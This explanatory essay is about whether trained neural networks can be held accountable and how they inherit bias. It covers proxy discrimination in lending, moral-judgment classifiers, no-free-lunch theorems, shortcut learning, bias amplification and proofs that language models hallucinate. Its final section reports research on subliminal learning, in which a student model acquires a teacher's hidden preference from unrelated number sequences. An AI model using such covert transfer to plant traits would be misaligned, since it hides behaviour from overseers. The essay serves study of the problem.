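# Accountability and bias in trained neural networks: can they explain their decisions, and do they inherit human errors?

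## What is the argument against letting trained networks make decisions?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that computes its answers using many adjustable numbers, whose values it learns from examples. Nobody writes down the rule it follows. Networks recognise faces, translate text and generate the replies of chatbots built on large language models. Some organisations also use them to help decide who gets a job or a loan.

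The objection to letting trained networks make decisions is old by the field's standards. Nobody can say why a network turned a particular person down, because nobody wrote the rule it follows. It will also repeat people's mistakes and prejudices, since it learned that rule from records of what they did and judged.

### How a network gets its rule

Suppose a lender wants a program to predict whether a borrower will repay, using only income and debt, each given as a number from 0 to 1. The program starts with an arbitrary number, called a weight, for each input, such as 0.5 for income and −0.25 for debt. For a past borrower with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.8, it computes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. This borrower repaid, which the lender's records code as 1, and that recorded answer is the example's label. A common measure of error is the square of the difference between the label and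 the output, here (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.

Training then changes the weights. For each weight, a little calculus gives the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The training procedure shifts every weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

With a step size of 0.1, the income weight rises to 0.608 and the debt weight moves to −0.106. The same borrower now scores 0.28, and the error drops to about 0.52. Debt now counts for less because this borrower had a lot of it and still repaid the loan. The procedure then moves on to the next borrower, usually going through the whole set of records many times.

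With two weights, anyone can still read the rule. A network computes many such weighted sums side by side, puts each result through a simple bend (turning negative values into zero, for instance) and feeds the bent results into another row of sums. The rows between input and output consist of "hidden units". Without the bend, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum. The bend lets the effect of income on the answer depend on everything else about the applicant, so no single weight records how much income counts. Language models learn by the same downhill steps, except that at first the label is the next piece of text.

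In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) writes that an inspector looking inside a trained network can find the value 0.42 at neuron 456, but the value means nothing to anybody. Nor can the inspector find where a given part of the training data had its influence. Demichelis mentions an image system that attached a human arm to its dumbbells, a mistake that is obvious in the picture but not contained in any line of the program. The system did this because somebody was holding the dumbbell in every training photograph.

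A decision tree also learns its rule from examples, but the rule is a branching series of tests. For example, the tree might check whether a loan applicant's income is above 30,000 and, if it isn't, reject the applicant if they have missed a payment in the last two years. If the tree is small, a clerk can trace how it reached any decision. Nobody wrote this rule either, so the complaint against networks must be about whether people can read the rule, not just that a machine found it.

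### The lender that could not see race

In the handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom and the AI theorist Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning program to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately withheld applicants' race from the program, and says it adopted the program partly for that reason. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel of human judges considers equally qualified, the program approves the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

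This goes wrong because another input, called a proxy, carries information about race. An address is a proxy where black and white families live in different districts. In the lecture slides *Ethical Aspects of Machine Learning (and AI)*, Beisbart (2023) says the general weakness of "fairness through blinding" is that the variables left in may correlate with the one taken out.

How easy it is to find the proxy depends on the type of program. If the bank used a complicated neural network, or a program produced by simulated evolution, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be "nearly impossible" to work out how race affects the decision. If it used a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a chart of which facts make which others more likely), an auditor may be able to discover that the program uses where applicants were born or used to live, and marks down those from mostly poor areas.

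This hedged claim is about how easily a program can be inspected. Some later summaries turn it into a general preference for decision trees, and even credit trees with the predictability of legal precedent. The chapter discusses precedent separately, as a demand on any program that takes over a social function, and doesn't mention trees there. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's story, the tree discriminates just as the network does, but its discrimination is easier to detect.

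The applicant's lawyers can make part of their case without opening the program. Suppose five of the ten applicants were white and five black. A program that approved five of them at random would pick exactly the five white ones once in 252 tries. Together with the falling approval rate, that is decent evidence that the outcome depends on race. But the lawyers still don't know how race affects the outcome, and without knowing that, the bank has trouble repairing the program or defending it.

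Why should a bank owe anyone the route? Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer that a program which takes over work with a social side takes over the demands that society makes on people who do that work. They go through several:

- Transparency: someone can inspect the program and find out how it reached a decision.
- Predictability: judges follow precedent so that people can sign contracts knowing how a court will read them, and people under the rule of a program need something similar.
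- Resistance to manipulation: a baggage scanner must not miss a pistol because a smuggler has laid a cleverly chosen shape beside it.
- Responsibility: when the system fails, there is a person to find. Giving an official the power to overrule the machine may not help much, since an official who will take the blame for a bad override has every reason to leave the machine's decision alone.

Their closing list also includes auditability, incorruptibility and "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". They call it a small sample, and stress that the same criteria apply to human officials. An unreadable network most plainly fails the demand for transparency, but it need not fail the others. Applicants could learn from experience what such a network approves, and so find it predictable, without anyone understanding why it approves them.

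In one place the chapter goes further than "nearly impossible" and imagines an applicant whom every bank refuses, for reasons that nobody can discover "even in principle". This is too strong a claim about networks. Anyone who has the network's file can look at every weight and rerun any decision as often as they like. They have all the information, but it is hard to make sense of.

### Accountability, explanation, justification

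People who make this argument usually call trained networks unaccountable. Much of the literature on AI takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a regulator, in which the actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences (quoted in Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, *No One to Blame*, 2026). *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) divides this into three phases: information, discussion and consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds that there must be standards to judge by and a set process for calling the actor to explain, so accountability requires more than being able to interpret the model. For example, a bank could fully understand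 its program without having to answer to anyone for its decisions.

These definitions leave open who the actor is. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the test to the AI itself and finds that in too many cases people cannot question it, discuss anything with it or sanction it. The mortgage network fails by that standard, but so does the decision tree, because nobody can sanction it either. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Maranke Wieringa's version, in which the actors are people, including developers and users, who must account for the system's design, use and outcomes. The argument against networks makes much more sense on this second reading, where the bank has to account for a program it cannot read.

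Even a perfect explanation would leave other obstacles to accountability. Nguyen and colleagues treat opacity as one condition that defeats it and an AI system's inability to bear consequences as another. A machine may also cause harm when no person meets the conditions for being responsible, a worry Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap".

Bovens's actor must both explain and justify a decision. An explanation tells what produced the decision, while a justification gives reasons why it was right by some standard. "The program turned her down because of the district she was born in" explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. "She already owes more than she can repay" might well justify the refusal, even if her debts played no part in it.

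If the first statement were the true explanation but the bank offered the second, its explanation would be plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation names what really drove the decision. Complete faithfulness is probably too much to ask. Demichelis quotes the inventors of LIME, a popular tool for explaining a program's outputs, who concede that a completely faithful explanation often has to be the full description of the model. He compares this with Borges's story of an empire that made a map as large as its territory, which later generations found useless. Any usable explanation therefore leaves things out, and it is unfaithful if it omits what drove the decision.

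The word "opaque" is also hard to define. Paul Humphreys called a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant steps. Beisbart observes that older, hand-written AI programs are opaque by this definition too, because hardly anyone can follow a million lines of code. Beisbart would instead call a method opaque to the extent that an average scientist finds it hard to know and understand why an outcome arose, which is closer to the rejected applicant's question.

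### Networks trained on moral verdicts

The same objection came up in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines some capacity for moral decisions. Researchers can write principles into a program, or they can train a network on cases labeled with the right verdicts, without giving it any principles.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini did the latter with a small network he called the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description adds a motive or a consequence, such as self-defence, revenge, money or the relief of extreme suffering. Guarini fed in each case one phrase at a time, and a copy of the 24 hidden units' values served as working memory. The target output was 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. He trained the version he published in 2013 on 59 cases and tested it on another 267.

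Some of the cases are based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which you wake up attached to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini labelled letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing someone to escape it as impermissible. After training on four cases of each sort, the network gave the matching verdict on all 33 test cases of each sort. Guarini takes no stand on whether these verdicts are correct, and the network's success has no bearing on that question. Someone who thought killing to escape a burden was permissible could have labelled those cases accordingly and trained a network to classify them that way.

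Beisbart's slides use this classifier to illustrate learning from intuitions about cases, and list two problems with the approach. Human biases in the training data pass into the program, and many networks are black boxes that offer no justification for their conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes Guarini's approach as learning from "known correct answers" to ethical dilemmas, but does not address who knows these answers. It also reports that Guarini considers learning from cases insufficient for machine ethics. He wanted to know whether a network could inform a debate among philosophers over whether moral judgment needs principles, and was not proposing to let it make decisions for people.

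Guarini also examined the inside of the network, which critics say is very hard to do. He treated the 24 hidden values for each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space. On a statistical measure of distance, one case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final answer was "impermissible". In further tests, the network classified killing with no motive or consequence as impermissible, and a case with a meaningless filler in place of the verb, followed by freedom from an imposed burden, as permissible. Guarini inferred that killing counts against an action throughout the network and escape from a burden counts in its favour, that escape outweighs killing in the hidden layer, and that the last set of weights reverses the balance.

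This explains the network's verdict, though Guarini offers it only as his best hypothesis. Finding it took a specialist a fair amount of work, even though the network has fewer than 800 connections (8 × 24 from the inputs, 24 to the output, and at most 24 × 24 from the working memory). The explanation also doesn't justify the verdict, because it shows that killing outweighs escape at the output but not why it should.

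Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, applied the approach on a much larger scale. Their system, Delphi, outputs moral judgments on everyday situations that users describe in their own words. Its output is favorable for helping a friend but unfavorable for helping a friend spread fake news. The team built Delphi by taking a language model with 11 billion weights and training it further on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments (*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, 2022). They reported that Delphi handled new situations well but had pervasive biases and inconsistencies.

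Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a model like Delphi should only be expected to mimic the people who supplied its data. Where the source datasets gave details of those people, they were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. Three crowd-workers voted on whether each model-generated judgment was plausible, and the majority's answer became the label, which discarded any dissenting view. Talat and colleagues also object to this in principle, because they think ethics comes from argument and dissent, which an average of opinions cannot replace. They add that Delphi lacks agency, so nobody can hold it responsible for its verdicts.

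A model's agreement with people does not show why it reached its verdict. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* gives the example of a model that rates killing four people as worse than killing one. A utilitarian, who adds up consequences, would agree, and so would a deontologist, who holds that killing is wrong whatever it achieves. Most people would want this rating, but it does not show which of the two principles, if either, the model has learned. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of Delphi's answers on American political controversies, relays the concern that language models can also be opaque for commercial reasons. That is a separate problem, because a company can keep even a readable decision tree secret.

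### The argument in steps

Put together, the mortgage case and the complaints about moral classifiers give an argument of roughly this form:

1. A trained network takes its rule from examples, and the examples record what people did or judged.
2. The rule consists of a great many weights, and no single weight has a meaning that a person can read.
3. So nobody can say why the network made a particular decision.
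4. A decision that seriously affects someone is accountable only if somebody can explain and justify it to a forum.
5. So the decisions of a trained network are unaccountable.
6. What people have done and judged in the past contains errors and prejudices.
7. A network that fits its examples well reproduces the patterns in them, errors and prejudices included.
8. So the decisions of a trained network are biased.

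The conclusions at steps 5 and 8 are separate, and either could hold without the other. People often confuse them, and the mortgage case encourages this because its program is both unreadable and prejudiced. A small decision tree trained on the files of a loan officer who disliked black applicants may well pick up his prejudice, but any auditor could see the postcode test in its second branch. If a large network is trained on entirely fair decisions and learns them properly, it will be fair too, though nobody will be able to read it.

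The weakest step in the first half of the argument is the inference that nobody can explain a network's decisions because nobody can read its weights. Guarini could not read his network's weights either, but he made considerable progress in explaining its decisions by changing the cases and observing the output. His network was tiny, though, and how well the same approach works with 11 billion weights is an empirical question.

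The second half of the argument depends heavily on what the labels record. If they record whether a loan officer approved a loan, the network learns from human judgments, which can be prejudiced. Repayment is an event, so a network trained on whether borrowers repaid doesn't copy anyone's opinion of them, though the records may have other flaws. Inherited bias means the errors and prejudices that a system picks up from its examples or from people who rate its answers.

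These two conclusions give a bank reason to do without networks only if whoever or whatever would decide instead is easier to hold to account or less prejudiced. In the mortgage case, the alternative includes the loan officers whose prejudices the bank had hoped to escape by buying the program.

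## Why does a network that learns from examples take over the errors in them?

The word "bias" has two meanings in machine learning. An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the same examples, and no learner can generalise without one. The applicant suing the mortgage lender is complaining of inherited bias, which comes from the examples or the raters. Every learner is biased in the first sense, but that doesn't excuse a bank whose program turns down black applicants.

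Even researchers who study only unfairness use "bias" for two different things. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 415 papers in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* and found persistent confusion between accuracy that differs across groups and predictions that depend on group. A face recognition system that makes more mistakes about women than about men has uneven accuracy. If a loan program approves men more often than women, its predictions depend on sex, and an auditor can see this without knowing who would have repaid. Checking the program's accuracy does require knowing that, so errors in the repayment records can make that check unreliable.

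### Why every learner needs a preference

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs inductive bias, meaning any basis for choosing one rule over another besides agreement with the examples. A learner without this bias has to keep every rule that fits the examples. For each case it has not seen, half of those rules give one answer and half give the other, so it can only repeat the answers in its examples.

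Suppose a lender asks three yes/no questions about whether a borrower has a job, owns a home and has other debts. The answers give eight kinds of borrower. A rule predicts "repays" or "defaults" for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each new kind of borrower in the records halves the number of rules that still fit. After seven kinds, two rules are left, and they differ only in what they predict for the eighth.

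Suppose the eighth kind is the jobless tenant with debts, and the other seven all repaid. The two remaining rules are that everybody repays, and that everybody repays except jobless tenants with debts. A learner that prefers short rules will choose the first, and a loan officer who thinks three bad signs together are worse than two may choose the second, but neither preference comes from the records.

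David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer turned this point into the "no-free-lunch" theorems in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version with eight kinds of oatmeal, each either tasty or not. After a learner has seen whether each of six kinds is tasty, four possible rules for classifying all eight still fit. Whatever the learner guesses about the last two kinds, it gets both right under one of these rules, one right under two of them, and neither right under the fourth, for an average of half right.

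The general theorem covers any finite set of cases with yes/no labels, where error means the share of cases outside the training sample that the learner gets wrong. Averaged over all possible true rules, each given the same weight, the expected error of every learning algorithm is exactly 1/2. This includes an algorithm designed to predict the opposite of what the examples suggest.

The theorem depends on giving each rule the same weight. If all 256 rules are equally likely, seven kinds of borrower carry no information about the eighth, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They draw the weaker conclusion that no method working from data alone succeeds in every possible world. Wolpert later wrote in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that an algorithm's performance depends on how well its guesses fit the probabilities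 of the various true rules. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure, and that the preferences of neural networks suit that structure. This would explain why networks work at all, but it is a claim about the world that the theorem can't establish.

### How a wrong record becomes a wrong rule

Most training is a form of empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing, from the rules a program can represent, the one with the least average error on the examples:

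average error = (error on example 1 + … + error on example n) / n

The downhill steps that adjust a network's weights are a practical way to look for such a rule. If the set of available rules is not too flexible, a rule's average error on the examples approaches its expected error on new records from the same source as the number of examples grows. With enough data, the procedure therefore finds a rule that predicts the records almost as well as any available rule can. How well that rule predicts what actually happened depends on how accurate the records are.

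Suppose two racial groups of borrowers, A and B, are the same size, and 70% of each repay. The lender's staff wrongly recorded 30% of the group B borrowers who repaid as defaulters, perhaps because they logged B's late payments as defaults. Group B's recorded repayment rate is then 0.7 × 70% = 49%, while A's remains 70%. The lender removes race from the data and trains a network to predict repayment from postcode alone. But 90% of group A live in postcode 1 and 90% of group B in postcode 2.

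For borrowers whose inputs to the network are identical, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of their labels. In postcode 1 that average is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 49% = 67.9%. In postcode 2 it is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 49% = 51.1%.

| | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents from group A | 90% | 10% |
| Residents from group B | 10% | 90% |
| True repayment rate | 70% | 70% |
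| Predicted repayment rate | 67.9% | 51.1% |
| Decision with a 60% cut-off | approve | refuse |

With correct records, the lender would have approved everyone. Instead, it approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, so a gap of 21 percentage points in the records has become a gap of 80 points in decisions. Of every 1,000 people in group B, 700 would repay, and the lender refuses 630 of them.

The network's scores are closer together than the recorded rates, because postcode is an imperfect guide to race. The average score is 66.2% for group A and 52.8% for group B, a gap of about 13 points. The 60% cut-off, which somebody at the bank chose, magnified the error. A cut-off of 50% would have approved everyone, and one of 70% would have approved nobody.

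Removing race helped a little. With race in the data, the network would have predicted 70% for A and 49% for B, and all of A and none of B would have passed the same cut-off. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because the predictions would only get closer to 67.9% and 51.1%.

### When a bank can recover the true rule

In this example, a lender who suspects the records cannot find the error by studying them, because they would look the same if group B really did repay at 49%. As with the eighth borrower, the lender needs information from outside the data to tell whether the records are wrong.

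*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) makes assumptions strong enough to settle the question. The population has two groups, A and B, and B makes up a share r of it. The best possible rule for each group approves the same fraction of its members. People's actual outcomes contradict the rule at random, with the same probability η in both groups, so both groups repay at the same rate. Group A's record is correct. In group B's record, each good payer's file survives with probability β₊ and each bad payer's with probability β₋. Staff then mislabel each surviving good payer as bad with probability ν.

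The remedy is to minimise error on this corrupted record, subject to a fairness constraint called equal opportunity: the rule must approve the same share of recorded good payers in both groups. Blum and Stangl prove that, given unlimited data, this recovers the true best rule whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − (1 − 2ν)β₊η] > 0

Both inequalities are necessary. If the first fails, refusing everyone has the lowest error on the recorded data among the rules that meet the constraint, and if the second fails, approving everyone does. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below a third, both inequalities hold as long as some of B's good payers remain in the data with correct labels.

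The proof works because the corruption is random within group B. If a random selection of good payers is lost or mislabeled, the true rule still approves the same share of the rest, so it still meets the constraint. Under the constraint, refusing everyone in group B also means refusing everyone in group A, which would produce many errors on group A's correct records.

In the loan example, suppose the lender can see each applicant's group and counts all wrong decisions equally. The records list 51% of group B as bad payers, so a lender that only minimises errors refuses everyone in that group. Under equal opportunity, the lender approves everybody, because that contradicts 40.5% of the records, while refusing everybody contradicts 59.5%. This is the right decision, since 70% of each group would repay. Both inequalities hold, with left-hand sides of 0.19 and 0.49.

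Other fairness constraints do worse. Equalized odds also requires equal rates of wrongful approval. When some of B's good payers are mislabeled as bad, the true rule can violate this requirement because approving them counts as an error. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. If the true rule approves half of each group but half of B's good payers are missing from the record, it approves only a third of B's remaining files and violates demographic parity.

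Reweighting is another option. In the loan example, counting each recorded good payer in group B about 2.43 times restores the ratio to 70:30, and the predictions for both postcodes return to 70%. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can correct for missing files or wrong labels, but not always for both at once. It also requires knowing who belongs to group B, which is information the bank withheld from its program when it left out race.

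The result depends mostly on the assumption that both groups truly repay at the same rate. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this may not be realistic everywhere, but they point to alleged crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups that offend at similar rates. The proof also requires the errors to be random, so it would fail if staff had mislabeled mainly those good payers in group B who rent their homes. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of rules, provided that the most accurate rule in the class is fair and robust and the corruption satisfies certain conditions. A bank would still need some reason beyond its own files to believe that these assumptions hold.

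### Shortcuts

A network can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. The photographs used to train Demichelis's image system did show dumbbells, but they all showed arms too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Geirhos and colleagues with the term "shortcut learning", which means that a network exploits surface regularities instead of learning the intended task. It also cites work on BERT, an early language model, which judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by how many words they share. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other.

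Networks often take shortcuts because they have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes this as an inductive bias that networks have even before training. The bias is often useful, since many true rules are simple, but it does harm when an irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the relevant one.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when this happens. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description must include the rule itself and then whatever the rule fails to predict. An ideal learner would choose the rule with the lowest total:

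total cost = bits to state the rule + N × average excess bits per example

Here N is the number of examples. The running example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so the program can often succeed by looking at the background. Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.3 bits per photograph, while a rule about feathers and feet takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. With 1,000 photographs, the background rule needs only 400 bits in total, so it is preferred. The totals are equal at 3,000 photographs, and beyond that the rule about feathers and feet needs fewer bits.

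If every water bird in the collection is on water, however, the background rule causes no errors in training, and adding more photographs of the same kind won't correct it. The dumbbell pictures had the same problem. More pictures of people lifting dumbbells would not have helped, but a few of dumbbells lying on the floor might have.

According to this theory, more data can also do harm. Past some point, the ideal learner has enough data to justify a still more complicated rule that works out where each photograph came from and uses local quirks, which fail in a new place. Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to tell small digits from large ones in altered images of handwritten digits. The networks could also rely on ink colour, an easy shortcut, or faint watermarks, a complicated one. As the amount of data grew, the networks changed which features they relied on as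 the theory predicted. This is good evidence for the theory on a task built to fit it, but much weaker evidence about loan files.

### How a gap can grow

Bias amplification occurs when a trained model shows a larger disparity between groups than its training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, traces the term to work by Zhao and colleagues on recognising situations in pictures. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) measures amplification by subtracting the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the model's output. In the postcode example, the result is 80 − 21 = 59 points if the output is the decision, but about −8 points if it is the average score. An auditor could therefore find that the same program amplifies or reduces the bias, depending on which output they use.

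*BRIDGE the Gap* is about automated scoring of work by pupils who are still learning English. Empirical risk minimisation minimises average error, to which a small group contributes little. The model can therefore give fluent pupils high scores they don't deserve and withhold deserved high scores from the learners, which widens a gap already present in the human scores.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) found that gradient descent can itself cause bias. When examples are scarce, it overestimates the importance of features that predict the label only moderately well. If many such features point toward the same label, the model predicts that label more often than it should. Choosing the features more carefully reduced this bias without reducing accuracy.

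In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments with image classifiers. Bias amplification varied with the model's size, accuracy and overconfidence, the amount of training data and the stage of training. It appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class the model was meant to identify. This fits the theory of shortcuts and is a concern for lenders, because reading an applicant's postcode is easier than predicting whether they will repay.

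Settings chosen after training can also affect bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) studied programs that generate images by removing noise step by step, and found that using few steps reduced the bias and using many increased it.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, develop a mathematical theory for simplified models to study whether training one model on two groups widens the gap in error between them. They first train a separate model for each group and measure the difference in error, then train a single model on both groups and measure it again. They divide the second difference by the first, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification. If separate models have errors of 4 and 6, and a joint model has errors of 4 and 10, the ratio is 6/2 = 3.

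The theory gives exact formulas for these errors as the numbers of examples, features and weights grow large together, assuming that the data follow a bell curve and that training penalizes large weights. The ratio can exceed 1 even when the groups are equally large and no misleading correlation exists. Choosing the right penalty size, or stopping training at the right time, may avoid this. Some differences in error between groups remain no matter how many weights the model has.

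These models leave out the nonlinear functions that let real networks represent complicated rules. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that the models often can't approximate even a single nonlinear unit, so amplification may work differently in real networks. The theory does show that fitting one model to two populations can produce a disparity even when the labels contain no prejudice.

### False statements learned from true text

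Language models make many errors that appear nowhere in their examples. People call these errors hallucinations when they are plausible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proves that pretraining (learning to predict large amounts of text) should produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the text is true.

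The proof compares writing with judging. Mix true statements half and half with random plausible errors, and ask which are which. Any language model can act as the judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Then for any error-free training distribution and any base model, meaning a model after pretraining only,

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ

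The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold, as the difference between how often the model's own statements score above 1/|E| and how often training statements do. A more general theorem, which covers answers to questions, replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

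A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will generate some false ones, unless it is badly calibrated. Pretraining pushes the model toward good calibration, because if it is miscalibrated, scaling some of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text.

The effect can be large for facts such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and that "I don't know" is also acceptable. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays then doesn't help predict the next person's. This is the no-free-lunch assumption again, and it is roughly true of birthdays.

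Their bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. Alan Turing had used a similar quantity to estimate what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the fish you catch belong to species you have caught only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next fish is a new species. With probability at least 99%, any algorithm trained on N examples satisfies

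error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Take 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration. The error rate is then at least about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that an efficient, calibrated algorithm can get very close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised by much. Errors on such facts should fall mostly on people whom the text rarely mentions. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

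The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), whose model did not include questions or the option to say "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the rate of hallucination as Kalai and Vempala predicted.

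Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, any innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Adding training data doesn't prevent this while the model still innovates.

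The proof assumes that few possible statements are true, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the data. The second assumption suits birthdays but not arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that nobody wrote down.

These theorems do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise answers "I don't know". It is badly calibrated as a model of text, but it doesn't need to model text well. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that models can abstain when uncertain.

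Kalai and colleagues blame the way people grade models for the fact that hallucinations survive post-training, the later stage that uses instructions, ratings or rewards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing always has at least as good an expected score as abstaining. They propose telling the model that an answer is worth giving only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, with a right answer earning one point and a wrong one losing three. (The penalty follows from their formula, t/(1 − t) for a confidence of t; their text gives two points for this case, which is a slip.)

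So cleaning the training text would help, but it would not be enough to make a model truthful. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the other causes of error, because base models also repeat the false claims in that text.

### Traits that pass through number lists

A network can also inherit a bias from examples that show no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pick up another's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. They called this subliminal learning.

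*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably when both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 family, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights.

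They also gave a theoretical account, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, under suitable conditions, training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

The lending program with two weights shows why. Teacher and student both start with weights of 0.5 for income and −0.25 for debt, and further training moves the teacher's weights to 0.6 and −0.15. The student is then trained on the teacher's output for a single borrower with income 1 and debt 1. The teacher's output is 0.45 and the student's is 0.25. One downhill step with a step size of 0.1 moves the student's weights to 0.54 and −0.21. For a borrower with no income and a debt of 1, this raises the student's output from −0.25 to −0.21, closer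 to the teacher's −0.15, even though the student was never trained on such a borrower.

If the student's weights start at 0.2 and 0.1 instead, the same lesson moves them to 0.23 and 0.13, and its output for the penniless borrower moves further from the teacher's. Training a student to match the teacher on one case also moves it toward the teacher on other cases if their weights started out the same, but it may not if they started out different.

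For small steps and squared error, a student that starts from the teacher's original weights never takes a first step against the teacher's change in weights, whatever the inputs are. If Δ is that change and J is the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output, the teacher's outputs have moved by JΔ and the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step and Δ is proportional to the squared length of JΔ, so it is never negative. Real experiments take many steps and usually train on sampled numbers, not on the teacher's exact outputs, so this argument explains their results only in part.

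Researchers disagree about how much the shared starting point matters in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transfer between an OLMo and a Qwen model, which belong to unrelated families, and found no transfer in either direction. The Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared starting point, because the same internal structures turn a preference into the same pattern of numbers only when the models share one.

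Tang and colleagues found transfer even between models that shared neither their starting weights nor the order of their pretraining data. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and data order, only 19% exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although one gained 61.1. The effect thus seems to be far stronger with a shared start, but not to strictly require one. Tang and colleagues may have found what others missed because they used much smaller models and many more training settings.

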